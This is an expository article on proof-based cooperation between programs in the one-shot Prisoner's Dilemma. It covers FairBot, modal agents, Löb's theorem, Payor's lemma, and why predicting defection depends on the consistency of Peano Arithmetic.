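# Proof-based cooperation and its reliance on the consistency of Peano Arithmetic

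## Agents that decide by proving things about each other

Proof-based cooperation lets two computer programs cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program reads the other's source code, looks for a formal proof about what the other will do, and cooperates only if it finds one. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) worked out the standard version in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, using proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), the usual formal theory of the natural numbers. Showing that two such programs cooperate does not require assuming that PA is free of contradictions, but predicting that an opponent will defect because its proof search has failed does.

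The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game for two players who each choose once, at the same time, between cooperating (C) and defecting (D). One common choice of payoffs is this, with the row player's number first:

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row plays D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects scores 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defecting is therefore better whatever the other player does. But if both players follow that reasoning, they get 1 each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

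Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two rational players who know each other to be rational should nevertheless cooperate. J. V. Howard, setting out the argument in 1988, compared them to two good students who work the same sum and so must get the same answer. Whatever one player decides, the other will decide too, which leaves a choice between 2 and 1. Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality. Barasz and colleagues, who retell the history, regard it as controversial whether similar minds are enough for the argument, and they start from a stronger assumption that is easier to make precise, namely that each player has some ability to predict the other's action. Ken Binmore had already suggested a formal setting for it in 1987: the players are machines, and before play they exchange their Gödel numbers, the numbers that code their programs. (Binmore himself still thought cooperation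 irrational.)

### Programs that read each other's source code

Suppose each player hands in a program instead of a move. Each program receives the other's source code as input and returns C or D. The notation X(Y) = C means that program X cooperates when it plays against program Y. The two simplest programs ignore their input: CooperateBot always returns C, and DefectBot always returns D. DefectBot never earns less than 1, but two DefectBots do no better than two ordinary defectors.

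An obvious improvement is to run the opponent and see what it does, which works against CooperateBot and DefectBot but fails when two programs, X and Y, try it on each other. X starts by running Y on the code of X. Y then starts by running X on the code of Y, and this inner copy of X runs Y again. No call ever returns, so neither program outputs a move.

The oldest working solution compares source code without running any program. R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates if its input is identical to its own source code and defects otherwise. McAfee wrote his in the language of recursion theory, Howard in BASIC. (A program can contain a description of its own text through a standard trick called quining. The diagonal lemma does the same for formulas of arithmetic.) Barasz and colleagues named this program CliqueBot. It is unexploitable, meaning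 that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. It is also stable in a sense that Moshe Tennenholtz made precise in 2004, when he studied the larger game in which people choose which program to submit. If one player submits CliqueBot, the other earns 2 by submitting it too and at most 1 by submitting any other program, because CliqueBot defects against it. Neither player gains by switching alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game.

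CliqueBot's weakness is that it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. *modal combat*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of adding comments to the source code. Comments don't change what the program does, but the commented and uncommented versions defect against each other and earn 1 each. Two CliqueBots that encode formulas as numbers in different ways also defect against each other. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues object in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, a later version of the 2014 paper, that this kind of cooperation requires coordination before the exchange of code, because the two programmers must already have agreed on the same text, character for character. A list of acceptable opponents allows cooperation with a few more programs, but then every pair of programmers has to anticipate each other's programs, and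 all the reasoning about who deserves cooperation happens outside the program.

In 2011, Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge instead looked for pairs of moves that fit both programs' rules at once. Barasz and colleagues object that there are often several such pairs, or none. For example, if both programs have the rule "do what the other does", mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit. If one has that rule and the other has the rule "do the opposite", no pair fits.

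Searching for proofs avoids all of these difficulties. A proof about Y does not require running Y to the end, and harmless changes to Y's text need not affect it. Rules that depend on what the opponent does may have two solutions or none, but rules that depend on what can be proved about the opponent always have exactly one, because of how provability works in arithmetic.

### What Peano Arithmetic proves about its own proofs

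PA has a few axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, together with the principle of induction. None of them mentions proofs, but every string of symbols can be given a code number, and so can a proof, which is a finite list of such strings. Whether a number *n* codes a proof of the sentence with code *m* is then a question about two numbers, which a computer can settle. This makes "some number codes a proof of φ in PA" itself a sentence of arithmetic, abbreviated □φ. The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* goes through the construction. The symbol ⊥ stands for a fixed contradiction, such as "0 is not equal to 0", so □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent, and ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent.

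PA can reproduce a good deal of ordinary reasoning about provability. Three facts carry nearly all of the later arguments:

- If PA proves φ, then PA also proves □φ, because checking a given proof is a finite computation.
- PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ), because putting a proof of φ after a proof of φ → ψ gives a proof of ψ.
- PA proves □φ → □□φ. This is the first fact carried out inside PA, and its full proof is long and tedious.

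A theory is *consistent* if it proves no contradiction, and *sound* if everything it proves is true of the natural numbers. Every sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory can be unsound, which matters for agents that rely on proofs. The standard example is PA plus the false axiom □⊥, which means that PA proves a contradiction. This theory is unsound because □⊥ is false, but it is consistent if PA is, since deriving a contradiction from □⊥ would amount to proving ¬□⊥ in PA, and a consistent PA has no such proof.

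Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that PA does not prove ¬□⊥ if PA is consistent. The argument uses a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to ¬□G, so that G amounts to "G is not provable". Using the three facts above, PA proves ¬□⊥ → ¬□G, which means that if PA is consistent, it does not prove G. If PA also proved ¬□⊥, it would prove ¬□G and therefore G. By the first fact, it would then prove □G as well as ¬□G, so it would be inconsistent.

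Anyone who accepts PA as sound can add the consistency of PA as an axiom, which gives the theory PA+1. The second incompleteness theorem also applies to PA+1, so one can then add the consistency of PA+1, and so on. In general, PA+0 is PA, and PA+(n+1) is PA+n with the further axiom that PA+n is consistent. If PA is sound, so is every theory in this sequence, since each new axiom is true.

The box is enough to describe these theories. PA+1 proves φ exactly when PA proves ¬□⊥ → φ. A proof of φ in PA+1 is a PA proof that may also use ¬□⊥ as an axiom. If we treat ¬□⊥ as a hypothesis instead, the same proof shows in PA that ¬□⊥ implies φ. Conversely, if PA proves ¬□⊥ → φ, then PA+1 does too, and it has ¬□⊥ as an axiom, so it proves φ. An agent can therefore check whether PA+1 proves φ by checking whether PA proves ¬□⊥ → φ, which is written □(¬□⊥ → φ).

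By the same equivalence, PA+1 is inconsistent exactly when PA proves ¬□⊥ → ⊥, a formula equivalent to □⊥. So "PA+1 is inconsistent" can be written as □□⊥, and the new axiom of PA+2 is ¬□□⊥. In general, the new axiom of PA+n is ¬□ⁿ⊥, where □ⁿ⊥ is ⊥ with n boxes in front. It implies all the earlier ones, because PA proves □ᵏ⊥ → □ᵏ⁺¹⊥ for every k. Hence PA+n proves φ exactly when PA proves ¬□ⁿ⊥ → φ.

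Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, is also indispensable. It states that if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ. PA therefore proves □φ → φ only for sentences φ that it already proves, even though everything PA proves is presumably true.

The proof resembles a paradox in which the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists" seems to prove that Santa Claus exists. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to □S → φ. The next step can be carried out inside PA. If S is provable, then so is □S → φ, and by the third fact □S is provable too, so φ is provable. PA therefore proves □S → □φ and, by the assumption, □S → φ. This is equivalent to S, so PA proves S. By the first fact PA also proves □S, and from □S and □S → φ it proves φ. The argument never assumes that PA is consistent. When φ is ⊥, the theorem becomes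 Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because □⊥ → ⊥ is the same as ¬□⊥, so if PA proves its own consistency, it proves a contradiction.

### Modal agents

Barasz and colleagues treat an agent as a formula of arithmetic with one free variable. Substituting the Gödel number of Y for the variable in X gives the sentence X(Y). X cooperates with Y if this sentence is true of the natural numbers and defects if it is false, so every match has an outcome, whether or not PA can prove what it is. These agents are idealisations, because an unlimited search through all proofs would run forever when there is no proof to find. LaVictoire and colleagues imagine them with access to an oracle that determines whether a given theory proves a given sentence. Programs that limit the length of proofs can imitate these agents, though less neatly.

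A *modal agent* is an agent whose action depends only on what is provable about its opponent's actions. The exact definition goes by rank. X is a modal agent of rank k if there are modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ of rank lower than k, and a formula φ, such that for every opponent Z, PA proves

[X(Z) = C] ↔ φ([Z(X) = C], [Z(Y₁) = C], …, [Z(Yₙ) = C]).

The formula φ may use the logical connectives and □, but every variable must be inside some □. Logicians call such a formula fully modalized. X's move can therefore depend on whether there is a proof that Z cooperates, but not directly on Z's move. The third parties Y₁, …, Yₙ let X check how its opponent plays against other agents, and the condition on rank prevents these checks from becoming circular. An agent of rank 0 checks only how its opponent plays against the agent itself.

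CooperateBot and DefectBot are modal agents of rank 0. CooperateBot's formula is always true, and DefectBot's is always false. FairBot also has rank 0, and it cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. PrudentBot has rank 1 because its decision also depends on how its opponent acts against DefectBot. CliqueBot is not a modal agent. Modal agents treat two opponents alike if PA proves that the two behave identically against everyone, but CliqueBot treats an exact copy of itself differently from an equivalent rewritten version.

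When two modal agents X and Y of rank 0 meet, p stands for "X cooperates with Y" and q for "Y cooperates with X". The definitions give two equations, p ↔ φ(q) for X and q ↔ ψ(p) for Y, and substituting the second into the first leaves one equation with p on both sides. For agents of higher rank, the equations also include terms for how X and Y treat simpler third parties, but those terms belong to matches of lower rank, which are solved first.

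A solution of such an equation is called a fixed point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently found the main result about fixed points in 1975. If p appears only inside boxes on the right-hand side, the equation has a solution that does not mention p, and any two solutions are provably equivalent. Barasz and colleagues use existence as their Theorem 4.2 and uniqueness as their Theorem 4.3. They apply the result to the game in Theorem 4.7. The sentence X(Y) satisfies the equation, so PA proves it equivalent to the modal solution. The outcome of a match between modal agents therefore depends only on their formulas, not on other details of their source code.

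### Computing a match by heights

A method similar to filling in a truth table finds the solution much faster than searching for proofs. It applies to modal sentences without variables, such as □⊥ or □□⊥ → □⊥, and every match between modal agents reduces to such a sentence.

Give each sentence a truth value at every height 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, by these rules:

- ⊥ is false at every height, and "not", "and", "or" and "implies" work at each height as they do in an ordinary truth table.
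- □φ is true at height n if φ is true at every height lower than n.

There are no heights below 0, so every sentence that begins with a box is true at height 0, even □⊥. □⊥ is false at height 1 and every height above, because ⊥ is false at height 0. □□⊥ is still true at height 1, because □⊥ is true at height 0, the only lower height. It is false at height 2, because □⊥ is false at height 1. Each additional box raises the height at which the sentence first becomes false by one.

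| Sentence | Height 0 | Height 1 | Height 2 | Height 3 and above | Weakest theory in the tower that proves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false | none |
| □□⊥ | true | true | false | false | none |
| □⊥ → □□⊥ | true | true | true | true | PA |
| ¬□⊥ | false | true | true | true | PA+1 |
| ¬□□⊥ | false | false | true | true | PA+2 |

The last column follows from these rules. PA proves a sentence exactly when it is true at every height, and PA+k proves it exactly when it is true at height k and every height above it. The sentence is actually true exactly when it is true at all sufficiently large heights, and this determines what the agents do.

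The table is linked to proofs in arithmetic by a modal logic called GL, after Gödel and Löb, whose axioms are the general laws of □, including a formal version of Löb's theorem. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL captures everything that PA proves about provability in this language. A few years earlier, Krister Segerberg had shown that GL proves a formula exactly when it holds throughout all models of a certain kind. These models are finite trees of "possible worlds", in which □φ is true at a world if φ is true at all the worlds visible from it, and no chain of worlds loops back. Arbital's *Provability logic* gives each world a number, which is 0 if no world is visible from it and otherwise one more than the highest number among the worlds it sees. This number is the world's height. (Arbital calls it "rank", which could be confused with the rank of an agent.) A world of height n sees worlds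 of every lower height and no others, and a sentence without variables has the same truth value at any two worlds of equal height, so one world for each height is enough.

Each height also represents a supposition about which theory in the tower is the first inconsistent one. At height 0 the sentence □⊥ is true, so the supposition is that PA is inconsistent. At height 1 it is that PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, and in general the first inconsistent theory at height n is PA+n. PA cannot rule out any of these suppositions, which is why a sentence has to hold at all heights before PA proves it. PA+k has the axiom ¬□ᵏ⊥, which is false below height k and true at all other heights, so a sentence only has to hold from height k upwards for PA+k to prove it.

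If PA is sound, every theory in the tower is consistent, so no finite height describes the actual situation. Large heights still give the right answer, because the truth value of every sentence without variables eventually becomes constant. If φ is true at every height, so is the boxed sentence □φ. If φ first fails at some height m, then □φ is true up to and including m and false at all heights above it. A boxed sentence thus changes its value at most once, from true to false, and a combination of finitely many boxed sentences must become constant at some height k. PA+k then proves the sentence if the constant value is true, and proves its negation if the value is false. Since PA+k is sound, whichever it proves is correct. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post that announced the 2014 paper, LaVictoire describes the convention in the same terms, evaluating outcomes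 on the understanding that PA is consistent, that PA+1 is consistent, and so on up.

The argument also proves the classical theorem that every modal sentence without variables is equivalent to some combination of ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on. This is because a boxed sentence whose inside first fails at height m has the same values as ⊥ preceded by m+1 boxes. Boolos (2010), in *On GL*, counts this "normal form theorem" among the oldest results of the subject.

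Heights also make Löb's theorem nearly obvious, because they let us see it as a form of induction. Suppose □φ → φ is true at every height. At height 0, □φ is true automatically, so φ is true. At height 1, φ is true at every lower height, so □φ is true, and therefore φ is true again. The same step works at every greater height.

Fixed points are unique for the same reason. If p appears only inside boxes in φ(p), then the value of φ(p) at height n depends only on the values of p at heights below n. The equation p ↔ φ(p) therefore fixes the value of p at height 0, which determines its value at height 1, and so on, so p has only one possible value at each height. This argument fails if p appears outside a box. The equation p ↔ p allows both values at each height and p ↔ ¬p allows neither, which are the problems with "do what the other does" and "do the opposite".

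To illustrate the procedure, let X be the agent that cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. X is a poor strategy because it cooperates with DefectBot, but it is easy to compute with. When X plays against itself, the equation is p ↔ ¬□p. At height 0, □p is true, so p is false. At height 1, □p is false because p failed at height 0, so p is true. At every later height, □p remains false for the same reason, so p remains true. The values false, true, true, true and so on are those of ¬□⊥, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives as the fixed point of ¬□p. The two copies of X therefore cooperate and earn 2 each. Their cooperation is provable in PA+1 but not in PA.

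With two different players, one fills in both columns together. Let Y be an agent that cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent *defects* against it, and let it meet X. The equations are p ↔ ¬□q for X and q ↔ □¬p for Y. At height 0 both □q and □¬p are true, so X defects and Y cooperates. At height 1 the values of the boxed sentences depend on height 0, where q was true and p was false, so both are true again and the moves stay the same. They also stay the same at all greater heights, because once two neighbouring heights give every boxed sentence the same value, all higher ones do too. X earns 3 and Y earns 0. This time PA alone proves the result, since the moves are the same at every height, including height 0.

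The calculation for a given match is never long, because each boxed sentence in it can change only once. Deciding whether GL proves an arbitrary formula is hard in general (PSPACE-complete), but there is a polynomial-time algorithm for sentences without variables, according to *provability logic*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum. Two of the paper's authors, Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, wrote a program that computes matches between modal agents, and the group used it to check their results.

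## Why two FairBots cooperate without assuming consistency

FairBot cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. This rule is p ↔ □q, where p is "FairBot cooperates with X" and q is "X cooperates with FairBot". Vladimir Slepnev first showed, in an unpublished draft, that FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, and Barasz and colleagues reproduce his proof.

The result is hard to guess because mutual cooperation follows FairBot's rule if each copy provably cooperates, but mutual defection also seems to follow it if neither copy finds a proof. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, over several talks, about a version of FairBot that stops searching at a fixed proof length. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% guessed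 that the search would run out and the programs would defect. Most often, they reasoned that a proof of cooperation would have to show that the other program finds a proof that the first program finds a proof, and so on forever, which no finite proof could do.

### The proof from Löb's theorem

When FairBot plays an exact copy of itself, p and q are the same sentence, so the definition becomes p ↔ □p. PA proves this equivalence, so it proves □p → p. By Löb's theorem, PA proves p, so FairBot cooperates with itself. Logicians call a sentence equivalent to its own provability a Henkin sentence, and Löb's 1955 paper showed that all such sentences are provable.

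The method of heights rules out mutual defection by the same induction used for Löb's theorem. At height 0, □p is true, so p is true, and therefore p is true at every greater height.

None of this assumes that PA is consistent. The equivalence p ↔ □p comes from how FairBot is built, and the proof of Löb's theorem uses only the diagonal lemma and the three facts about provability. The argument can also be carried out in the modal logic GL. The mathematics wiki nLab lists GL's axioms as the tautologies, the distribution of □ over implication and Löb's axiom □(□φ → φ) → □φ. GL does not prove ¬□⊥, the formula that expresses consistency, because it is false at height 0.

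FairBot would cooperate with itself even if PA were inconsistent. An inconsistent PA proves every sentence, including the sentence that the other player cooperates, and FairBot cooperates whenever there is a proof of that sentence. We don't need to assume that PA is sound either. Inferring that φ is true from a PA proof of φ normally requires some trust in PA, but here the existence of the proof makes FairBot cooperate.

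An agent that also required PA to be consistent would do worse. Suppose an agent cooperates if and only if PA is consistent and PA proves that its opponent cooperates. Against a copy of itself, the equation is p ↔ (□p ∧ ¬□⊥). At height 0, ¬□⊥ is false, so p is false. At every greater height, □p is false because p is false at height 0, so p is false there too. The two copies therefore defect and earn 1 each, even though PA is consistent.

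The one-line proof relies on the two players being identical, which Barasz and colleagues call a tidy logical accident. For the general case, they take two FairBots with different source code, FairBot₁ and FairBot₂. Let A be the sentence "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B the sentence "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁".

| Step | What PA proves | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □A → B and □B → A | Each FairBot cooperates if the other provably does |
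| 2 | (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B) | Ordinary logic, from step 1 |
| 3 | □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B) | A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each |
| 4 | □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B) | Steps 3 and 2 together |
| 5 | A ∧ B | Löb's theorem, applied to step 4 |

Only step 1 depends on how the agents are defined, and it uses only the half of FairBot's definition that makes it cooperate if there is a proof. The argument doesn't use the other half, that FairBot defects if there is no proof. There is therefore no need to show that a search fails, which is why the argument doesn't require consistency. It works for any two agents that satisfy step 1.

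The endless regress that most of the audience expected does not arise, because the proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referring sentence S instead. PA proves that S is equivalent to □S → φ. When φ is the statement that the agents will cooperate, Critch and colleagues phrase S as "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate."

Critch and colleagues find the proof somewhat unsatisfying because this sentence is hard to relate to anything the agents do. They conjecture that Löb's theorem can be proved without the sentence, by writing a proof that refers to itself as a whole and begins "This proof is a proof of C". Their first open problem is whether such a proof is possible.

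### FairBots that search in different theories

Unlike CliqueBots, FairBots can cooperate across encodings and programming languages. They can also search for proofs in different theories. According to Barasz and colleagues, it is enough that both agents' theories can prove every theorem of some shared theory that can prove the steps in the table and for which Löb's theorem holds.

In their example, a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 plays a FairBot that searches in PA+¬Con(PA), which is unsound because it adds the false axiom □⊥ to PA. The two theories contradict each other, but both contain PA, so PA can serve as the shared theory.

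Just as PA+1 proves whatever PA can derive from ¬□⊥, PA+¬Con(PA) proves whatever PA can derive from □⊥. The two definitions are therefore

A ↔ □(¬□⊥ → B) and B ↔ □(□⊥ → A).

Suppose PA proves A ∧ B. Then it also proves ¬□⊥ → B and □⊥ → A, because a provable sentence follows from any hypothesis, so both agents cooperate. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), and by Löb's theorem it proves A ∧ B. Each agent finds this proof in its own theory. The proof uses neither of the extra axioms, so it does no harm here that one of them is false.

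*Comparing Payor & Löb*, a LessWrong post, calls cooperation based on Löb's theorem very fragile. It argues that a difference in strength between the players' theories can determine whether they cooperate, even if both players are nearly certain that both theories are sound. But this criticism is mainly about a more general kind of agent, which searches for provable consequences of each possible action and takes the action with the best one. Two FairBots still cooperate if one or both use a theory stronger than PA, because PA already proves everything they need.

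### The same theorem can produce defection

Critch and colleagues also study an agent called CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). It searches for a proof that its opponent defects against it, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. They call the length-limited FairBot DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation").

Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other, while two copies of CUPOD defect. Critch and colleagues say that many readers expected CUPOD to reach mutual cooperation more easily because it looks more generous. CUPOD defects only against opponents that provably defect, so it never exploits anyone if its proof system is sound, whereas DUPOC only makes sure that nobody exploits it.

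Let d be the sentence "CUPOD defects against its copy". Without a limit on proof length, CUPOD's definition gives d ↔ □d, which is the equation for FairBot against its copy with defection in place of cooperation. PA proves □d → d, so by Löb's theorem it proves d. Critch and colleagues prove the result for searches with a sufficiently large length limit, using a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length. The same version gives cooperation for DUPOC.

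Löb's theorem does not favour cooperation. If two agents each take a certain action whenever they can prove that the other takes it, then both take it, whether the action is cooperation or defection. The outcome depends on which action a proof triggers and which is the default, taken when the search finds no proof. FairBot defects by default and cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, so two copies of it cooperate. CUPOD reverses these roles, so two copies of it defect. A comment under *Comparing Payor & Löb* uses the term "harmful fatalism" for an agent that brings about a bad outcome because it believes in that outcome, and CUPOD fits the description.

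The theorem gives no such result when CUPOD plays FairBot, because a proof triggers a different action in each. With p for "FairBot cooperates" and q for "CUPOD cooperates", the equations are p ↔ □q and q ↔ ¬□¬p, and the heights give:

| | Height 0 | Height 1 | Height 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | C | D | D |
| CUPOD | D | C | C |

Both searches fail, so FairBot defects by default and earns 3, while CUPOD cooperates by default and earns 0. The moves at height 0 are different, so PA cannot prove this outcome, although PA+1 can. Critch and colleagues conjecture the same outcome for the length-limited versions but leave it open. They say a proof seems to need some way to reason about one agent's search running out while the other agent cannot prove that it does.

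Critch and colleagues also apply the contrast between the two agents to human institutions. Suppose two companies inspect each other's rules, culture and staff, and each is disposed to cooperate once it knows that the other will. A signed statement that both will cooperate could then be enough to make them do so, without enforcement. The statement is circular in the same way as the reasoning of two FairBots, which is valid. Institutions that cooperate only because they cannot predict each other are like CUPOD, and more openness could lead them to defect. Critch and colleagues advise such institutions to change their policies before revealing how they work. The formal results support these conclusions only to the extent that a company's reasoning about another resembles a proof search.

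### Payor's lemma

A shorter proof of cooperation avoids Löb's theorem and its self-referring sentence. It uses a result by James Payor that Andrew Critch named Payor's lemma: if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

The proof takes six steps, all of them about what PA proves:

1. x → (□x → x). This is a tautology, since a true sentence follows from anything.
2. □x → □(□x → x). This puts a box around both sides of step 1.
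3. □(□x → x) → x. This is the assumption of the lemma.
4. □x → x. This follows from steps 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x). PA has just proved □x → x in step 4, so it also proves that it is provable.
6. x. This follows from steps 5 and 3.

One could finish the proof at step 4 by applying Löb's theorem, but this is unnecessary because Payor's lemma has a stronger assumption than Löb's. The proof of Payor's lemma does not assume consistency, and unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, it does not need □φ → □□φ.

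*Comparing Payor & Löb* explains the difference between Löb's theorem and Payor's lemma by calling □x "belief" in x, □x → x "reliability", and □(□x → x) "trust", the belief that one's belief in x is reliable. Löb's theorem then means that trust in x implies belief in x. Payor's lemma means that if trust in x provably implies x, then one believes x.

To use the lemma in the Prisoner's Dilemma, we need an agent with a matching rule. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, another LessWrong post, defines a "Payorian FairBot", which cooperates if and only if it is provable that its own provable cooperation implies its opponent's cooperation. In symbols, the rule is

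p ↔ □(□p → q).

A comment under the post explains the idea behind it. When an agent works out what its opponent will do, it may notice that the opponent is checking whether the agent itself provably cooperates. The answer is up to the agent, so it can suppose the answer is yes and see what the opponent would do. But "implies" here is only the ordinary "if … then" of logic and does not mean that one action causes the other. If the opponent always cooperates, the implication is trivially true, so a Payorian FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, as FairBot does.

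When a Payorian FairBot plays its copy, its rule becomes p ↔ □(□p → p), where p is the statement that it cooperates. The right-to-left direction is the assumption of Payor's lemma, so PA proves p and the two copies cooperate.

*Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* (August 2026) restates the two-player argument in terms of betrayal. One player betrays another if it defects even though there is a proof that the other cooperates. A fair player defects if and only if it is possible that its opponent betrays it, where "possible" means that there is no proof to the contrary. This is the same as the Payorian rule, because □p → q is false exactly when the opponent defects despite a proof that the fair player cooperates.

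A fair player never betrays anyone. Suppose there is a proof that its opponent cooperates. Since betrayal includes defecting, there is also a proof that the opponent does not betray, so the fair player cooperates. If both players are fair, each can prove by this same argument that the other never betrays anyone, so both cooperate.

Let a and b be the statements that the first and second players cooperate, with the rules a ↔ □(□a → b) and b ↔ □(□b → a). If PA proves b, it also proves □a → b, and then a follows by the rule for a. So PA proves □b → a. It therefore proves □(□b → a), and b follows by the rule for b. The same argument with the players exchanged shows that PA proves a. The two players may have completely different source code.

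The retelling describes the usual argument as discouraging. Under the ordinary definition of FairBot, each player suspects that the other will defect because of the same suspicion, and only a theorem of logic rules out this circle. By contrast, a player could actually reason through the argument from betrayal when deciding what to do.

Possible worlds give another way to compare the two arguments. Suppose a fair player A defects in some world. Then that world sees a second world in which its opponent B betrays A, meaning that B defects there and A cooperates in every world visible from there. But B is fair too, so the second world must see a third world in which A betrays B, and therefore defects. This contradicts A's cooperation in every world visible from the second world. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* counts this argument as going two worlds deep, and finds that the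 corresponding argument for the original FairBot goes four worlds deep.

### The two rules define the same agent

The new rule is equivalent to FairBot's, though it looks different. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* now links to a post of 18 July 2026 titled *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*. The result is also stated in *is there only one fairbot*, which outlines a proof. One substitutes □q for p in the Payorian rule, checks that the resulting formula is a theorem of GL, and uses the uniqueness of fixed points.

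The substitution gives

□q ↔ □(□□q → q).

For the left-to-right direction, if PA proves q, it also proves □□q → q, because a proved sentence follows from any hypothesis. For the other direction, suppose PA proves □□q → q. PA also proves □q → □□q, so it proves □q → q, and by Löb's theorem it proves q. Löb's axiom lets us carry out this whole argument inside PA.

Therefore □q is a solution of p ↔ □(□p → q). Since p appears only inside a box on the right-hand side, any other solution is provably equivalent to □q. So an agent that follows the Payorian rule satisfies p ↔ □q against every opponent, which is the definition of FairBot. Conversely, the same calculation shows that every FairBot satisfies the Payorian rule.

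Two players that follow the Payorian rule can prove without Löb's theorem that they cooperate, but proving that they are FairBots requires it. This division can still be useful, because once we know the two definitions are equivalent, we can use whichever gives the easier proof.

Other definitions also describe FairBot. *is there only one fairbot* shows this for Slepnev's original definition, which differs from the one in the 2014 paper. The post also raises the question of whether every unexploitable agent of rank 0 that cooperates with itself is FairBot. According to a comment under the post, the answer is yes for agents whose formulas have no box inside another box. Such an agent, if unexploitable, must have a formula equivalent to ⊥, □⊥, □q ∧ ¬□⊥ or □q. Of these, only □q, which is FairBot, cooperates with itself. The formula □q ∧ ¬□⊥ belongs to the agent that insists on consistency.

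The answer is no when a rule can contain nested boxes. The comment gives the example of an agent with the rule p ↔ □□q, which cooperates if PA proves that PA proves its opponent cooperates. Against a copy of itself, the rule becomes p ↔ □□p. PA proves □p → □□p and therefore □p → p, so the copies cooperate by Löb's theorem. But GL does not prove that □□q is equivalent to FairBot's condition, □q, and an opponent that reads both programs can treat the two agents differently.

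The equivalence between the Payorian rule and FairBot's also depends on □ meaning provability. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* reads □x as saying that the probability of x is above a fixed threshold between 0 and 1. Payor's lemma still holds, because a provable sentence has probability 1, and if x provably implies y, then y is at least as probable as x. But Löb's theorem fails. As *Comparing Payor & Löb* points out, someone can be confident that their opinion about x is accurate and still think that x is improbable. The proof that the two rules define the same agent uses Löb's theorem, so it fails too.

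For agents that search for proofs, however, the two rules lead to the same action in every match, so Payor's lemma makes it easier to prove that FairBots cooperate but does not change what else one has to assume about them. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* reports the surprising result that even proving that the new rule defects against DefectBot requires assuming consistency.

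## Why predicting defection requires consistency

FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA proves that DefectBot defects against everyone, so if PA is consistent, PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. FairBot therefore finds no such proof and defects by default, and both players earn 1.

This short argument assumes that PA is consistent, and no other argument can avoid doing so. Let p be "FairBot cooperates with DefectBot" and q be "DefectBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's rule is p ↔ □q. Since PA proves ¬q, it proves that q is equivalent to ⊥, and the rule becomes

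p ↔ □⊥.

FairBot therefore cooperates with DefectBot if and only if PA is inconsistent, so "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. PA cannot prove this statement unless PA is inconsistent, while PA+1 has it as an axiom.

| | Height 0 | Height 1 and above |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot | C | D |
| DefectBot | D | D |

A commenter under *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* suggests thinking of such a table as a conversation over several days, in what Sam Eisenstat has called "discursive time". Each box refers to earlier days, so FairBot cooperates today if its opponent cooperated on every earlier day. On the first day there are no earlier days, so FairBot cooperates even with DefectBot. It defects from the second day on. The move the agents settle on is the one they actually make.

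FairBot does not have to prove anything about consistency in order to defect. It defects because there is no proof to find. The assumption matters to anyone who wants to predict the defection, including a third agent whose own move depends on the prediction. An agent that cooperated only with opponents that PA proves to defect against DefectBot would never cooperate with FairBot. (PrudentBot avoids this by running the same test in PA+1.)

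### Proving that a search succeeds or fails

If FairBot's search succeeds, PA proves that the opponent cooperates. PA can check that proof, so whenever FairBot cooperates, PA proves that it does.

If the search fails, there is no proof to check. The claim that no number codes a proof of q covers infinitely many candidates. If q is unprovable, PA proves of each particular number that it does not code a proof of q. But these are infinitely many separate theorems, and a single proof is finite, so it cannot list them all.

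PA does prove many other general statements about the natural numbers, by induction for instance, so the infinity of cases is only part of the explanation. The rest is that an inconsistent theory proves every sentence. If there is even one sentence that PA does not prove, PA is consistent, and PA can reproduce this reasoning. It proves ⊥ → q, hence □⊥ → □q, and hence

¬□q → ¬□⊥.

For any sentence q, if PA proved that an unlimited search for a PA proof of q fails, however hopeless the search, it would also prove its own consistency. In terms of heights, every boxed sentence is true at height 0, so its negation cannot be true at all heights. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it never proves that FairBot defects, whatever the opponent.

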